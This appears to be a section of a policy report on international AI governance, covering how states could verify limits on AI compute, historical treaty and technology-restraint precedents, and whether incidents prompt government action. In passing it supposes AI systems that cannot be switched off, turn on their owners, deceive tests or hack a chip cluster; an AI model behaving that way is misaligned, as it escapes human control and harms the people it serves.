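Governments also have to decide how much uncertainty about compliance they will accept. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Seismometers could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and each side knew that inspectors could also be spies. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that both numbers were political rather than scientific judgements about acceptable uncertainty. The two sides also disagreed about other things, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

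Coe and Vaynman picked their three cases for variety, so the cases can't show how often the trade-off prevents a deal. But the arms races in them account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries, so the trade-off is at least not rare.

### Technologies that resist control

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines why the trade-off between detecting violations and exposing other secrets is so much worse for some technologies than for others. It classifies 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves by how easy it is to tell military from civilian uses and how widely armed forces and the economy use them. Inspectors need to see more when the two uses look alike, and what they see is more likely to expose other secrets when the technology is widely used.

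| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, as with long-range missiles since the 1970s | Agreements with restricted inspections or none, as with warships and aircraft |
| **Military use hard to distinguish** | Agreements with intrusive inspections, as with nuclear material | A "dead zone", as with cyber weapons, drones and, since 1970, satellites |

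The nuclear case shows that states can check compliance even when a weapons technology resembles a civilian one. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, so only inspectors can tell what it is doing. States accepted inspectors because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West Germany worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb. In the "dead zone", where military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart and inspections would reveal much about a country's other forces, almost every attempt at control failed. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

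Vaynman and Volpe disagree with Coe and Vaynman about why missile limits became possible in the 1970s. They think better satellites mattered less than changes to the missiles, which had moved into silos and no longer looked like space rockets. If they are right, states can sometimes make a technology easier to verify by changing where and how they keep it.

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to meet "insurmountable challenges", because an AI system's purpose is hidden in its code and AI will be part of almost everything. This argument is persuasive for military AI, such as targeting software. It applies less clearly to limits on training frontier AI, which takes thousands of specialised chips in buildings with large power supplies. Vaynman and Volpe's data exclude the means of producing weapons. They say including these technologies would have made their results look stronger,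 but also that states had little reason to limit them. Daley places large training clusters between a missile silo, which is easy to see and identify, and a fermenter, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating how states use technologies in the dead zone instead of whether states possess them. They admit that states would then discover violations only after the damage was done. States may be able to accept that for attacks on satellites, but not for an AI system that nobody can switch off.

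### What could be checked

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that governments badly want an agreement but that some may spend billions of dollars to break it secretly. It recommends tracking chips rather than searching for hidden data centres, because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced chips. The table shows what the main kinds of check could do.

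| Check | What it could show | What it might also reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counts and registers | Where declared chips are, and who owns them | How much compute a state could mobilise | Undeclared chips, and what any chip is doing |
| Power use | Large sites and, with a sensor at the chip, whether its work fits what the owner declared | How busy a laboratory is, and how reliable its equipment | Small sites, and the purpose of the work |
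| Data-centre inspections | Whether the chips are present and connected as declared | Bottlenecks, and which sites do military work | Changes between visits, unless cameras stay behind |
| Network limits and recordings | Whether chips exchange enough data for a large training run | The data itself, if someone records it | Training that needs little communication |
| Hardware attestation | A chip's rough location, or a record of its work | The pace of a laboratory's experiments | Chips without secure hardware |

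Inspectors could start checking AI chips now. Governments would declare their data centres, and inspectors would check a random sample of the chips against a register and leave cameras to detect any removals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as ready to use, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Recruiting inspectors could be hard. According to AMC Insights (2026), nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Inspectors would also have to revise their procedures constantly, whereas chemical weapons inspection procedures have stayed largely the same since 1997.

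Hardware attestation, in which a chip supplies evidence of where it is or what it is doing, would need fewer visits. For example, a chip could exchange signals with servers around the world, and the response times would show roughly where it was. But each chip identifies itself with a secret digital key, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips protect this key well enough against a determined state. They thought in 2024 that a secure version was at least two years away. Each government would also need to be confident that the other had not tampered with the design.

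Finding undeclared chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, argue that states could track new chips, because very few companies can make them or their essential parts, and could monitor declared chips or, as a last resort, cut off their power. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. The research group Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but the sites it identified housed only 15 per cent of the total. Epoch looked for large facilities using public sources, so governments with informants and intelligence agencies should do better. Even so, hundreds of thousands of chips, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. The search also gets harder as the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, because satellites reliably find only sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts,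 enough for roughly 10,000 advanced chips.

Researchers differ in how hopeful they sound about verification. *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that states could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Scher and Thiergart warn that most of the methods they reviewed still need years of work, but they think many agreements could be verified even if states needed them very soon, because physical access can often substitute for missing technology. On either account, states could verify at least some limits on AI. What they can verify depends on how much access they will give, and giving access could expose secrets.

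### Trials since 2024

Researchers have recently run several experiments on how to learn what chips are doing without learning much else. Scher and Thiergart had thought it would probably be difficult to classify a chip's work from signals such as its power use if the owner was trying to deceive the inspector. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a version of this approach on one chip by clamping a sensor to its power supply. He fitted a detector using only recordings of permitted work, so it needed no examples of cheating. On the day of the test, the detector caught all 188 episodes of hidden training that he scored, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

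Kimpson's model was tiny by frontier standards, and he did not test an opponent who adapted to the detector. The method also depends on complete and unfalsified recordings of the permitted work. If the recordings are faulty, the detector can miss hidden training while appearing to work normally. An inspector can look for this problem by openly running some training and checking whether the detector flags it, but this test catches only some failures.

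Another approach is to monitor and limit the traffic between chips. During a large training run, many copies of a model have to keep exchanging updates, but they don't need to when answering users. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) measured the difference on two linked servers. Training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between them, whereas generating text, images and video took less than 1 megabyte a second once the model had loaded. A limit of 1 megabyte a second would therefore allow ordinary use but make training impractically slow. The limit was also effective against a published training method that needs much less communication, though better methods could narrow the gap. The trial used only four chips, and the monitoring ran on the developer's own machines, so a real system would need strong protection against tampering.

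Inspectors could also record some of the data going into and out of a data centre and rerun part of the declared work to see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart called it "a tall order" to build a computing centre that both sides would trust to do this. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) proposes that each side rerun the work on equipment it trusts, and that the two sides compare results under controls that protect confidential data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related design for recording everything that crosses the boundary of a data centre. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* puts the cost of recording at the boundary at less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's upfront cost. Recording inside the data centre is much harder. *Verifying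 International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that each recording point would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors would have to take random samples or analyse the data as it passed.

There has also been progress on testing a model without either side revealing its secrets. OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes an early pilot with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic, which used an open-source model in place of a proprietary one. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports a later test of a proprietary Google model, using confidential questions from Singapore's AI Safety Institute and the industry group MLCommons. An article in Lawfare argues that such methods improve on human inspectors because inspectors remember whatever they see, whereas both sides can read a program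 line by line to confirm that it reports only what they agreed. These methods are the best answer so far to the trade-off between verification and secrecy. But the participants in these pilots wanted them to work, and a hostile state might attack the hardware that the program runs on.

### What compute does not show

Even if states knew everything about the world's large data centres, their oversight would have gaps. Developers can spread a training run across several sites, so Scher and Thiergart think inspectors may have to watch even fairly small sites. Algorithms also improve, so a run under a fixed compute limit may produce a more capable model each year. States could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor more sites and more owners.

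Governments could also restrict research that improves algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify such restrictions, including ways to find covert projects and to monitor organisations that do high-risk work. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower protections to be effective for many kinds of rule. These measures can detect activity that a chip register can't, but they require monitoring people as well as machines, which makes the trade-off worse.

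Models can also gain abilities after training. Daley cites reasoning models, which can do more without a new training run when they have more compute to work through a problem. A network limit that allows ordinary use would allow this too. He still defends monitoring training compute in the near term, because a large run needs chips, power and coordination, which all leave evidence before the model is finished. He does not expect training compute to remain a good guide to what AI can do.

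### Whether better monitoring helps

Coe and Vaynman expect better sensors to help arms control, because a state that can see enough from outside doesn't need to send inspectors. Daley is less sure. He argues that better monitoring could make it harder for the United States and China to reach an agreement that requires them to declare large training runs in advance but doesn't limit those runs. AI tools that help an inspector spot a forbidden run might also help the inspector infer from a series of routine reports how fast a laboratory is running experiments or how reliable a country's computing is. A government must also consider what its rival could learn from the same records with the tools available in ten years.

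A government that fears spying releases less information, which leaves its rival with more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival state use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which make the first government more afraid of spying. There was a similar dispute about cheating under a nuclear test ban. Opponents assumed the conditions that would make cheating easiest, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that got caught.

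In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis raises both the chance of detection and what the monitoring state could gain from a conflict. The room for agreement grows or shrinks depending on which rises faster, and Daley has no measurements to show which does. His warning is most convincing for checks that collect a lot of raw data, and weaker for a device like the missile sensor of the 1980s, which gave inspectors only the one fact they needed.

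Daley mainly proposes building more checks of that kind. He calls the property "filterability". He wants designers to state what each check reveals beyond compliance, test what an adversary could infer by combining many reports, and limit how long anyone keeps the data. The inspected state should also be able to confirm for itself what inspectors collected and passed on. Coe and Vaynman suggest a neutral inspectorate that reports only whether a state is complying, but they note that both sides would have to trust it to be impartial and free of spies. That trust would be hard to establish after what the CIA did in Iraq.

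Daley proposes that the two sides agree in advance which threats to test against, so that opponents can't raise a new technical doubt whenever a deal comes close. Independent teams would repeat the tests, and everyone would see how uncertain the results were. He also wants monitoring during training, a quick procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties settled beforehand, because discovering a forbidden run after the developer has finished and copied the model would be too late. He thinks these measures would slow the cycle of suspicion but not end it.

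Joint testing could begin before there is a treaty to verify. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades working out how to detect nuclear tests, and its methods later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Since there is unlikely to be that much time for AI, Daley suggests short rounds of testing that each country could start separately or scientists could start unofficially.

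## What past treaties and abandoned technologies show

The nuclear test ban is one of many precedents, and people who argue about AI tend to choose the ones that support their case. Nearly every country has refrained from human cloning, but no industrial power refrained from using the steam engine. With nuclear weapons, the two leading states raced for decades, agreed on limits, and have now let the last of those limits lapse.

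How often something has happened depends on which group of cases you count, and AI belongs to many groups at once. This is called the reference-class problem. Suppose a forecaster believes that states restrained 60 per cent of dangerous civilian technologies and 10 per cent of militarily useful ones (both numbers are invented). If she gives the military cases four-fifths of the weight, she puts the chance of restraint at 20 per cent. If she gives the civilian cases four-fifths, she gets 50 per cent from the same historical evidence.

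There is no formula for choosing the right group of past cases, but some features plainly matter. A technology's economic value determines how much people give up by holding back, and its military value determines whether a rival could exploit their restraint. Holding back is easier when outsiders can see violations, few actors have to take part, and those actors agree about the danger. The ratings below are rough judgements.

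| Case | Economic value | Military value | Visible to outsiders? | Who must hold back | Agreement about the danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Low so far | None | Partly | Any skilled fertility laboratory | Wide |
| Nuclear power | High | Indirect | Yes | Governments and utilities | Disputed |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Moderate, with substitutes | Slight | Yes, in the air | A few large producers at first | Wide by the late 1980s |
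| Biological weapons | None, though the research has civilian uses | Disputed | Hardly | Any state with good laboratories | Wide |
| Long-range nuclear missiles | None | Very high | Yes, since satellites | Two states, now perhaps three | Wide |
| Frontier AI | Very high | Very high | Large data centres yes, software hardly | A few companies and their governments | Disputed |

Frontier AI doesn't match any other row in the table. It has few producers, as ozone-destroying chemicals did, but it is worth far more to its producers than those chemicals were to theirs, and parts of the work are nearly as easy to hide as a biological weapons laboratory.

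Hindsight also distorts the comparison. When people give up a technology early, they never find out what it was worth, so it may look worthless afterwards. Sceptics can then argue, sometimes correctly, that giving it up was no real sacrifice.

### Technologies that people held back

In a 2022 essay, Grace challenged the assumption that slowing a valuable technology would be radical. She listed technologies that she guessed had substantial economic value but had progressed far more slowly than they could have, because of worries about safety or ethics. They included nuclear power, fracking, gene drives, geoengineering and a good deal of medical research.

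A list that contains only restrained technologies shows that restraint can happen, but not how often. It also doesn't show what caused the restraint, which matters because a government can't reproduce weak demand the way it can copy a law.

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genetic material from different organisms. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the moratorium with graded safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health made similar rules a condition of its funding in 1976, then relaxed most of them over the next few years as the feared hazards did not appear. By 1982 insulin from engineered bacteria was on sale.

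So a professional norm came first, and a funder's rules then reinforced it, without a treaty. The episode is a good precedent for pacing but a weak one for a long halt, since most of the delays to experiments lasted less than a year. The scientists involved were also few, mostly knew one another, and had no large business to protect.

Human cloning and heritable gene editing have stayed rare for much longer. Grace points out that countries have barely pursued them, without any explicit deal, even though they might make a country more competitive. A 1997 European convention does forbid heritable changes to the human genome, and a protocol to it forbids cloning people, but the United States, China and Britain have not joined. The UN General Assembly's 2005 declaration on cloning is non-binding. National laws and scientific disapproval have been the main restraints. When the Chinese researcher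 He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of twin girls, scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison for three years.

Weak demand also helped limit human cloning and embryo editing. Cloning often fails in animals, and couples who carry a genetic disease can usually screen embryos instead of editing them. A government that wanted a more intelligent population would have to wait about two decades for the children to grow up, so it has little reason to panic if a rival starts first. A company or country that falls behind in AI, by contrast, may feel the effects within months.

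Nuclear power is much more valuable, and countries made different choices about it. Germany shut its last reactors in 2023 under a national law, while France relied on nuclear power for most of its electricity and China kept building reactors. American utilities had cancelled many reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and construction costs were rising. Safety rules added to those costs, though economists dispute how much. The case shows that voters and regulators can hold back a valuable industry, but also that other countries may not follow, which is what worries people about AI.

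Grace concludes more broadly that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year. This is good evidence that valuable inventions don't always arrive as soon as they can. But penicillin was delayed because hardly anyone recognised its value, and investors already recognise the value of AI.

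### Counting what treaties achieve

Most of these cases involved no treaty, so they provide little evidence about whether treaties work. The broadest statistical evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022), which pooled existing evaluations the way medical researchers pool drug trials. According to co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the team went through about 24,000 records and found 224 relevant studies, of which about 82 gave enough detail to combine. The analysis covered 53 treaties.

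The team converted each result into a Z-statistic, which measures how far an estimate lies from zero relative to its margin of error. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters and security had no significant intended effect on average. Some looked harmful. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

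Outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency showed no benefit. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums did better. Effects also looked larger when researchers measured them at signing than at ratification, which may mean negotiating changes behaviour more than the legal obligation does.

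This seems to count against an AI treaty, especially one that relies on countries reporting to each other, but Hoffman and colleagues included only treaties among more than two countries. That excludes the American–Soviet missile agreements, the closest precedents for a deal between Washington and Beijing. Roughly 250,000 treaties exist, and some accounts wrongly say the study analyzed that many. A treaty can also appear to have no effect because there is too little evidence, and Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough to tell. A Z-statistic also doesn't measure how much good a treaty did, because a small effect can score higher than a large one if there is more data on it.

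Selection is a harder problem, because countries choose which treaties to join. *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?* (Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks, 2016) tested how badly this can mislead by rerunning 94 analyses from 16 published studies of outcomes that have little to do with trade, such as torture and literacy. Each rerun added a variable for whether a country belonged to the World Trade Organization or its predecessor. Membership had a statistically significant "effect" about 34 per cent of the time, compared with the roughly 10 per cent expected by chance. Joining a treaty on trade in endangered species appeared to cut infant mortality by 8 per cent. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes made it worse.

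The countries most willing to comply with a treaty are usually also the most willing to join it, which makes treaties look more effective than they are. If that bias runs through the studies that Hoffman and colleagues pooled, their discouraging result for most fields, if anything, overstates how well treaties work. Their favourable result for trade also becomes less certain. Two of the largest social benefits they found were lower child labour and easier migration among members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, and Chaudoin and colleagues found many false positives for outcomes like these, which are only distantly related to trade.

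With human rights, selection bias may instead make treaties look less effective than they are. Yonatan Lupu, a political scientist whose work Washington Monthly described, argues that these treaties appear to increase abuses largely because of which states sign them. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (Simmons and Hopkins, 2005) argues that even if willing states are the first to join, a treaty may still hold them to their commitments later. For example, a government that opposes a treaty may inherit it from one that supported it.

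The finding about enforcement needs the same caution. States may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply. If so, adding penalties to a treaty that no member intends to keep would achieve little.

### Ozone and germ weapons

Two treaties show more clearly than the averages why some agreements succeed. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foams. Governments first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs and soon agreed to phase them out. The world has since eliminated about 98 per cent of ozone-depleting substances.

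The incentives to support the Montreal Protocol were unusually good. Before the United States ratified it, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the country would gain more than $3 trillion, mostly from avoided skin-cancer deaths, at a cost of about $21 billion. The United States, the largest producer of CFCs, would have gained far more than it spent even by acting alone, so it did not face a prisoner's dilemma. DuPont, the biggest manufacturer, at first fought controls but came to support international limits, and it was well placed to sell the substitutes.

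Other countries had less reason to act, but the treaty gave them incentives to join. Members restricted trade in CFCs with non-members, so countries that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Developing countries got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1991, money to cover their additional costs.

Cheating could also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after Chinese authorities cracked down.

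Sandler (2017), in *Environmental cooperation*, contrasts this success with the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, which the United States never ratified and which did little to curb emissions. Both treaties sought a benefit that every country would enjoy whether or not it helped pay for it. But nearly all economic activity produced greenhouse gases, and in 1997 replacing fossil fuels was far more expensive than replacing a refrigerant.

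The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and banned a whole class of weapons, had even wider agreement about the danger. President Nixon had already renounced American biological weapons in 1969, partly because his advisers thought they added little to a nuclear arsenal. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of violating it can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

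Around the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet government greatly expanded its secret biological weapons programme. It hid much of the work inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat and set out to use the genetic techniques whose safety Western biologists were debating at Asilomar. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992.

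Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who later moved to the United States, recalled believing that the Americans were secretly doing the same. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in 1991. His account suggests that suspicion helped sustain the programme, as in an assurance game, though he can't speak for the leaders who ordered it.

Governments spent years in the 1990s negotiating a system of inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk, another example of the transparency–security trade-off. Little appears to have changed since. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* supports extending the convention to cover screening by sellers of synthetic DNA, but predicts that consensus on new obligations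 would be hard to reach.

The convention has had some value. No state now openly claims a right to these weapons, and most have probably kept their word. But most of those states may never have wanted the weapons much, and it failed to stop the large power that did.

Few companies can make advanced chips, so members of an AI agreement could deny them to outsiders, much as the Montreal Protocol's members did with CFCs. But AI lacks a cheap substitute like those that replaced CFCs. An agreement would be far easier if a safer kind of system earned developers as much as the dangerous kind, and no developer has shown that it has one. Like germ research, AI research also has legitimate uses that provide cover for forbidden ones, so a treaty that relied on everyone's horror at the outcome would repeat the convention's mistake.

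### Limits between nuclear rivals

Rival states sometimes agree to limit their weapons. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement*, counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, which makes them slightly more frequent than wars between states. Her count is broad enough to include terms that winners imposed on losers, as at Versailles, yet she still calls arms control relatively rare.

The most important series of such agreements ended on 5 February 2026, when New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two largest arsenals now have no binding limits for the first time in more than half a century. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) recounts how the treaty weakened before it expired. Inspections stopped in 2020 because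 of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation, though Moscow promised to respect the caps.

Putin later offered to keep to the limits for another year if Washington did the same. Donald Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each, and Beijing says they should make deep cuts before asking it to accept limits. Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Kang reports in *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* that they promised talks on reducing nuclear risks but announced no arms control agreement.

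China's objection could easily recur with AI, because a state that is behind has reason to see a cap on everyone's development as a way to keep it behind.

Some specialists think such talks are futile. Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, argues in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* that Russia and China want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to stabilise, so the three have no common goal for a treaty to serve. He repeats the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when it is needed least. He also cites repeated Soviet cheating and the build-up of Soviet missiles after the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

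Rivals can agree on arms control without good relations. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on intermediate-range missiles removed a whole class of weapons while relations were tense, and it lasted three decades before Russian violations and an American withdrawal ended it. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) notes that the two sides negotiated it while the Soviet Union was breaking earlier agreements, including the missile-defence treaty, which it had violated by building a large radar at Krasnoyarsk. Moscow resolved those violations only in 1989. The paper argues that rivals don't need to trust each other to make a deal, but each must believe that the other sees some benefit in it.

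*Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* (Weisiger, 2024) argues that leaders do not see the lack of an agreement as harmful enough to worry about. They also fear that if they seem eager, the other side will demand concessions elsewhere. If the American government asked for an AI deal, Beijing might first demand looser controls on chip exports.

Vaynman argues that arms control becomes more likely when political upheaval makes a rival harder to predict. A state that is 90 per cent sure its rival would cheat has no reason to negotiate. If a new leader or a domestic crisis brings that nearer to 50 per cent, a deal may be worth the risk, provided it comes with intrusive monitoring. In 1987 American officials were arguing about whether the Soviet Union's new leaders meant what they said, while Soviet advisers were studying Ronald Reagan's troubles at home. If she is right, a deal on AI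 could become possible suddenly, and governments could take advantage of that only if they already had monitoring methods that both sides would accept. Her theory is about when states sign agreements, though, and those agreements may still fail.

### What carries over to AI

The sceptic's premise was that states have seldom given up a technology that promised them great advantage. The record supports only the narrower claim that verified restraint between military rivals is rare. This counts against a treaty-based halt more than against milder measures. Restraint in general is common, and it usually comes from national laws, professional norms, funders' rules or a lack of customers, which is encouraging for licensing and for parallel national laws.

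Neither fact settles the AI case, partly because AI differs from nuclear weapons in ways that could make agreement either harder or easier. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limits when each already had thousands of warheads, so a few hidden missiles would not have changed much, whereas a hidden AI project might change a great deal. That makes an AI agreement harder to keep. On the other hand, governments convinced that a superintelligence would probably turn on its owner would have good reason to hold back whatever others did, much as the United States had with CFCs in 1987. The record of other technologies can't show whether governments will come to believe that.

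## Whether a serious incident would make governments act

A serious incident might convince governments that AI is dangerous. People who expect states to restrain AI often expect them to act after such a warning shot, which would frighten officials before anything irreversible happened. Sceptics reply that governments will not act in time. They may mean that governments won't notice the danger, will notice but not care enough to pay for a remedy, or will care but move too slowly.

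These claims can come apart. Voters and politicians might all be alarmed, for example, and still not pass a law before they needed it.

### Whether anyone would notice

Yudkowsky long expected there to be little to notice. In a 2011 debate with Hanson, he described "a brain in a box in a basement", a scenario in which a small team has a new insight and builds an AI that can reprogram itself and then advances rapidly within weeks or hours. In a 2017 essay, he argued that AGI would have no fire alarm, meaning no event after which people could call for action without fear of looking foolish.

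Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023) called this the assumption of an inattentive humanity and argued that events were proving it wrong. By November 2023, President Biden had issued an executive order on AI safety, Britain was hosting a summit, and Congress had held hearings, although AI had done little harm and had hardly affected the economy.

Barnett predicted that governments would adopt broad safety rules as companies released more powerful systems, then tighten them as the systems improved and public fear grew. He reasoned that people think ahead and often listen to experts, and that AI would improve visibly over years, leaving time to study its failures. He estimated a 60 to 90 per cent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Habryka had told him that he did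 not expect policies of this kind, such as tests robust to deception. Still, Barnett was not especially optimistic about the results, and he worried more about hasty, badly designed rules than about having none.

He also recalled a disagreement that turned out to be relevant to 2026. In a story about the coming decades, Marius Hobbhahn had imagined that an AI would hack a large cluster of chips and that the public would forget such incidents as quickly as it forgets oil spills. Stefan Schubert found this implausible because, he wrote, people understand oil spills and don't expect them to get worse every year, whereas AI is new, poorly understood and growing more powerful.

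Some politicians were paying attention to the risks of advanced AI before any serious incident. Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* describes a congressional hearing where one member called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. Another member at the hearing was preparing an "AGI Safety Act".

### The gain-of-function argument

Sceptics who accept that governments will notice often doubt that they will care enough, and their main evidence comes from virology. Gain-of-function research alters infectious agents, sometimes making them deadlier or more contagious, to learn how they spread and cause disease. An accident in this research could start a pandemic, and some people suspect that such an accident started COVID-19.

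In early 2021 Nate Soares of MIRI was advising people to treat pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, Soares (2022) reported that the practice had gone badly. The pandemic had killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars, yet campaigners for a ban on gain-of-function research had managed "approximately nothing". That ban should have been far easier to get than a halt to AI. Public money often pays for gain-of-function research, and Soares thought the only people pushing for it were a handful of researchers who found it interesting. AI has enormous commercial interests behind it, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.

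John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, made the same point by asking how a demonstration of AI's abilities would lead the world's governments to work together to prevent dangerous AI, when they had not even banned gain-of-function research.

One reply was that the two fields have different institutions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much American medical research, was a decades-old bureaucracy that disliked listening to outsiders, while AI had no equivalent. Officials kept asking what they should do about AI, and the experts had no answer or contradicted each other, so an expert consensus might be enough to make officials act. Another commenter doubted this and asked what exactly a law banning AI would prohibit. He also thought that a small group with its careers at stake usually beats a public that is only mildly interested.

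Others objected to drawing so much from one case. In the LessWrong discussion of Soares's post, Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that a government can be competent at one task and incompetent at an easier one, which might leave a 10 per cent chance of sane behaviour on AI. Another participant thought that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, because the incentives to get the weapons were much bigger. A reader on another forum listed cases in which governments had responded strongly to a threat, including the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Y2K computer bug and the tracking of asteroids. He thought it helped if the harm was sudden, if it might reach the decision-makers themselves, and if a workable response already existed.

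A defender of Soares replied that nobody disputed this. Governments sometimes do well, but stopping dangerous AI would be harder than anything they have done, so a plan that depends on them needs evidence that someone can get a government to do better than it has before. COVID-19 was probably the best chance to find out. This argument is better than the simple analogy, but it assumes that AI requires government action on an unprecedented scale. Soares recognised that some people think a modest intervention would be enough, and admitted that he did not really understand their view.

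A government's response to an incident may also depend on what it regards as a threat. One commenter pointed out that the pandemic had been terrible for people but had, if anything, made states stronger, so states had little reason to fear the next one. AI might look different to them. On 7 October 2022, the day after Soares's post, the United States imposed sweeping controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China, despite the cost to its own companies. Another commenter thought this should end the debate, because Washington had plainly put AI in a different category from virology. Washington had done so, but the controls were meant to hold back a rival. They show that the government sees AI as a source of power, and it could hold that view without caring much about misalignment.

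### What became of gain-of-function research

Soares's example is now partly out of date. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to tighten control of risky biological research, and on 20 July 2026 the White House approved a policy to carry out the order. In *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, Bhattacharya (2026) described it as the first explicit federal prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* (2026). The government may still fund a borderline project if an independent body finds it falls outside the ban.

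The prohibition covers only research that the federal government pays for. Jones Day (2026) noted that, according to the policy itself, stopping all such work by American organisations would take further legislation. More than six years after the pandemic began, one country has stopped paying for the research. This undermines the claim that governments do nothing, but it falls far short of the global ban Soares had in mind. An equivalent measure for AI would hardly affect companies that raise their own money, and six years would be far too long.

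The episode is also awkward for Soares's critics. The NIH's resistance to outsiders stopped mattering once the White House wanted a different policy and had appointed a director, Jay Bhattacharya, who promised stronger oversight at his confirmation hearing. The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* describes virologists who had defended the research as completely sidelined. The ban also went ahead without agreement among experts. The American Society for Microbiology objected that the policy would impede the response to future outbreaks (ASM, 2026). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted stricter controls, said the policy could turn out too permissive or too restrictive, depending on how officials applied it (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*).

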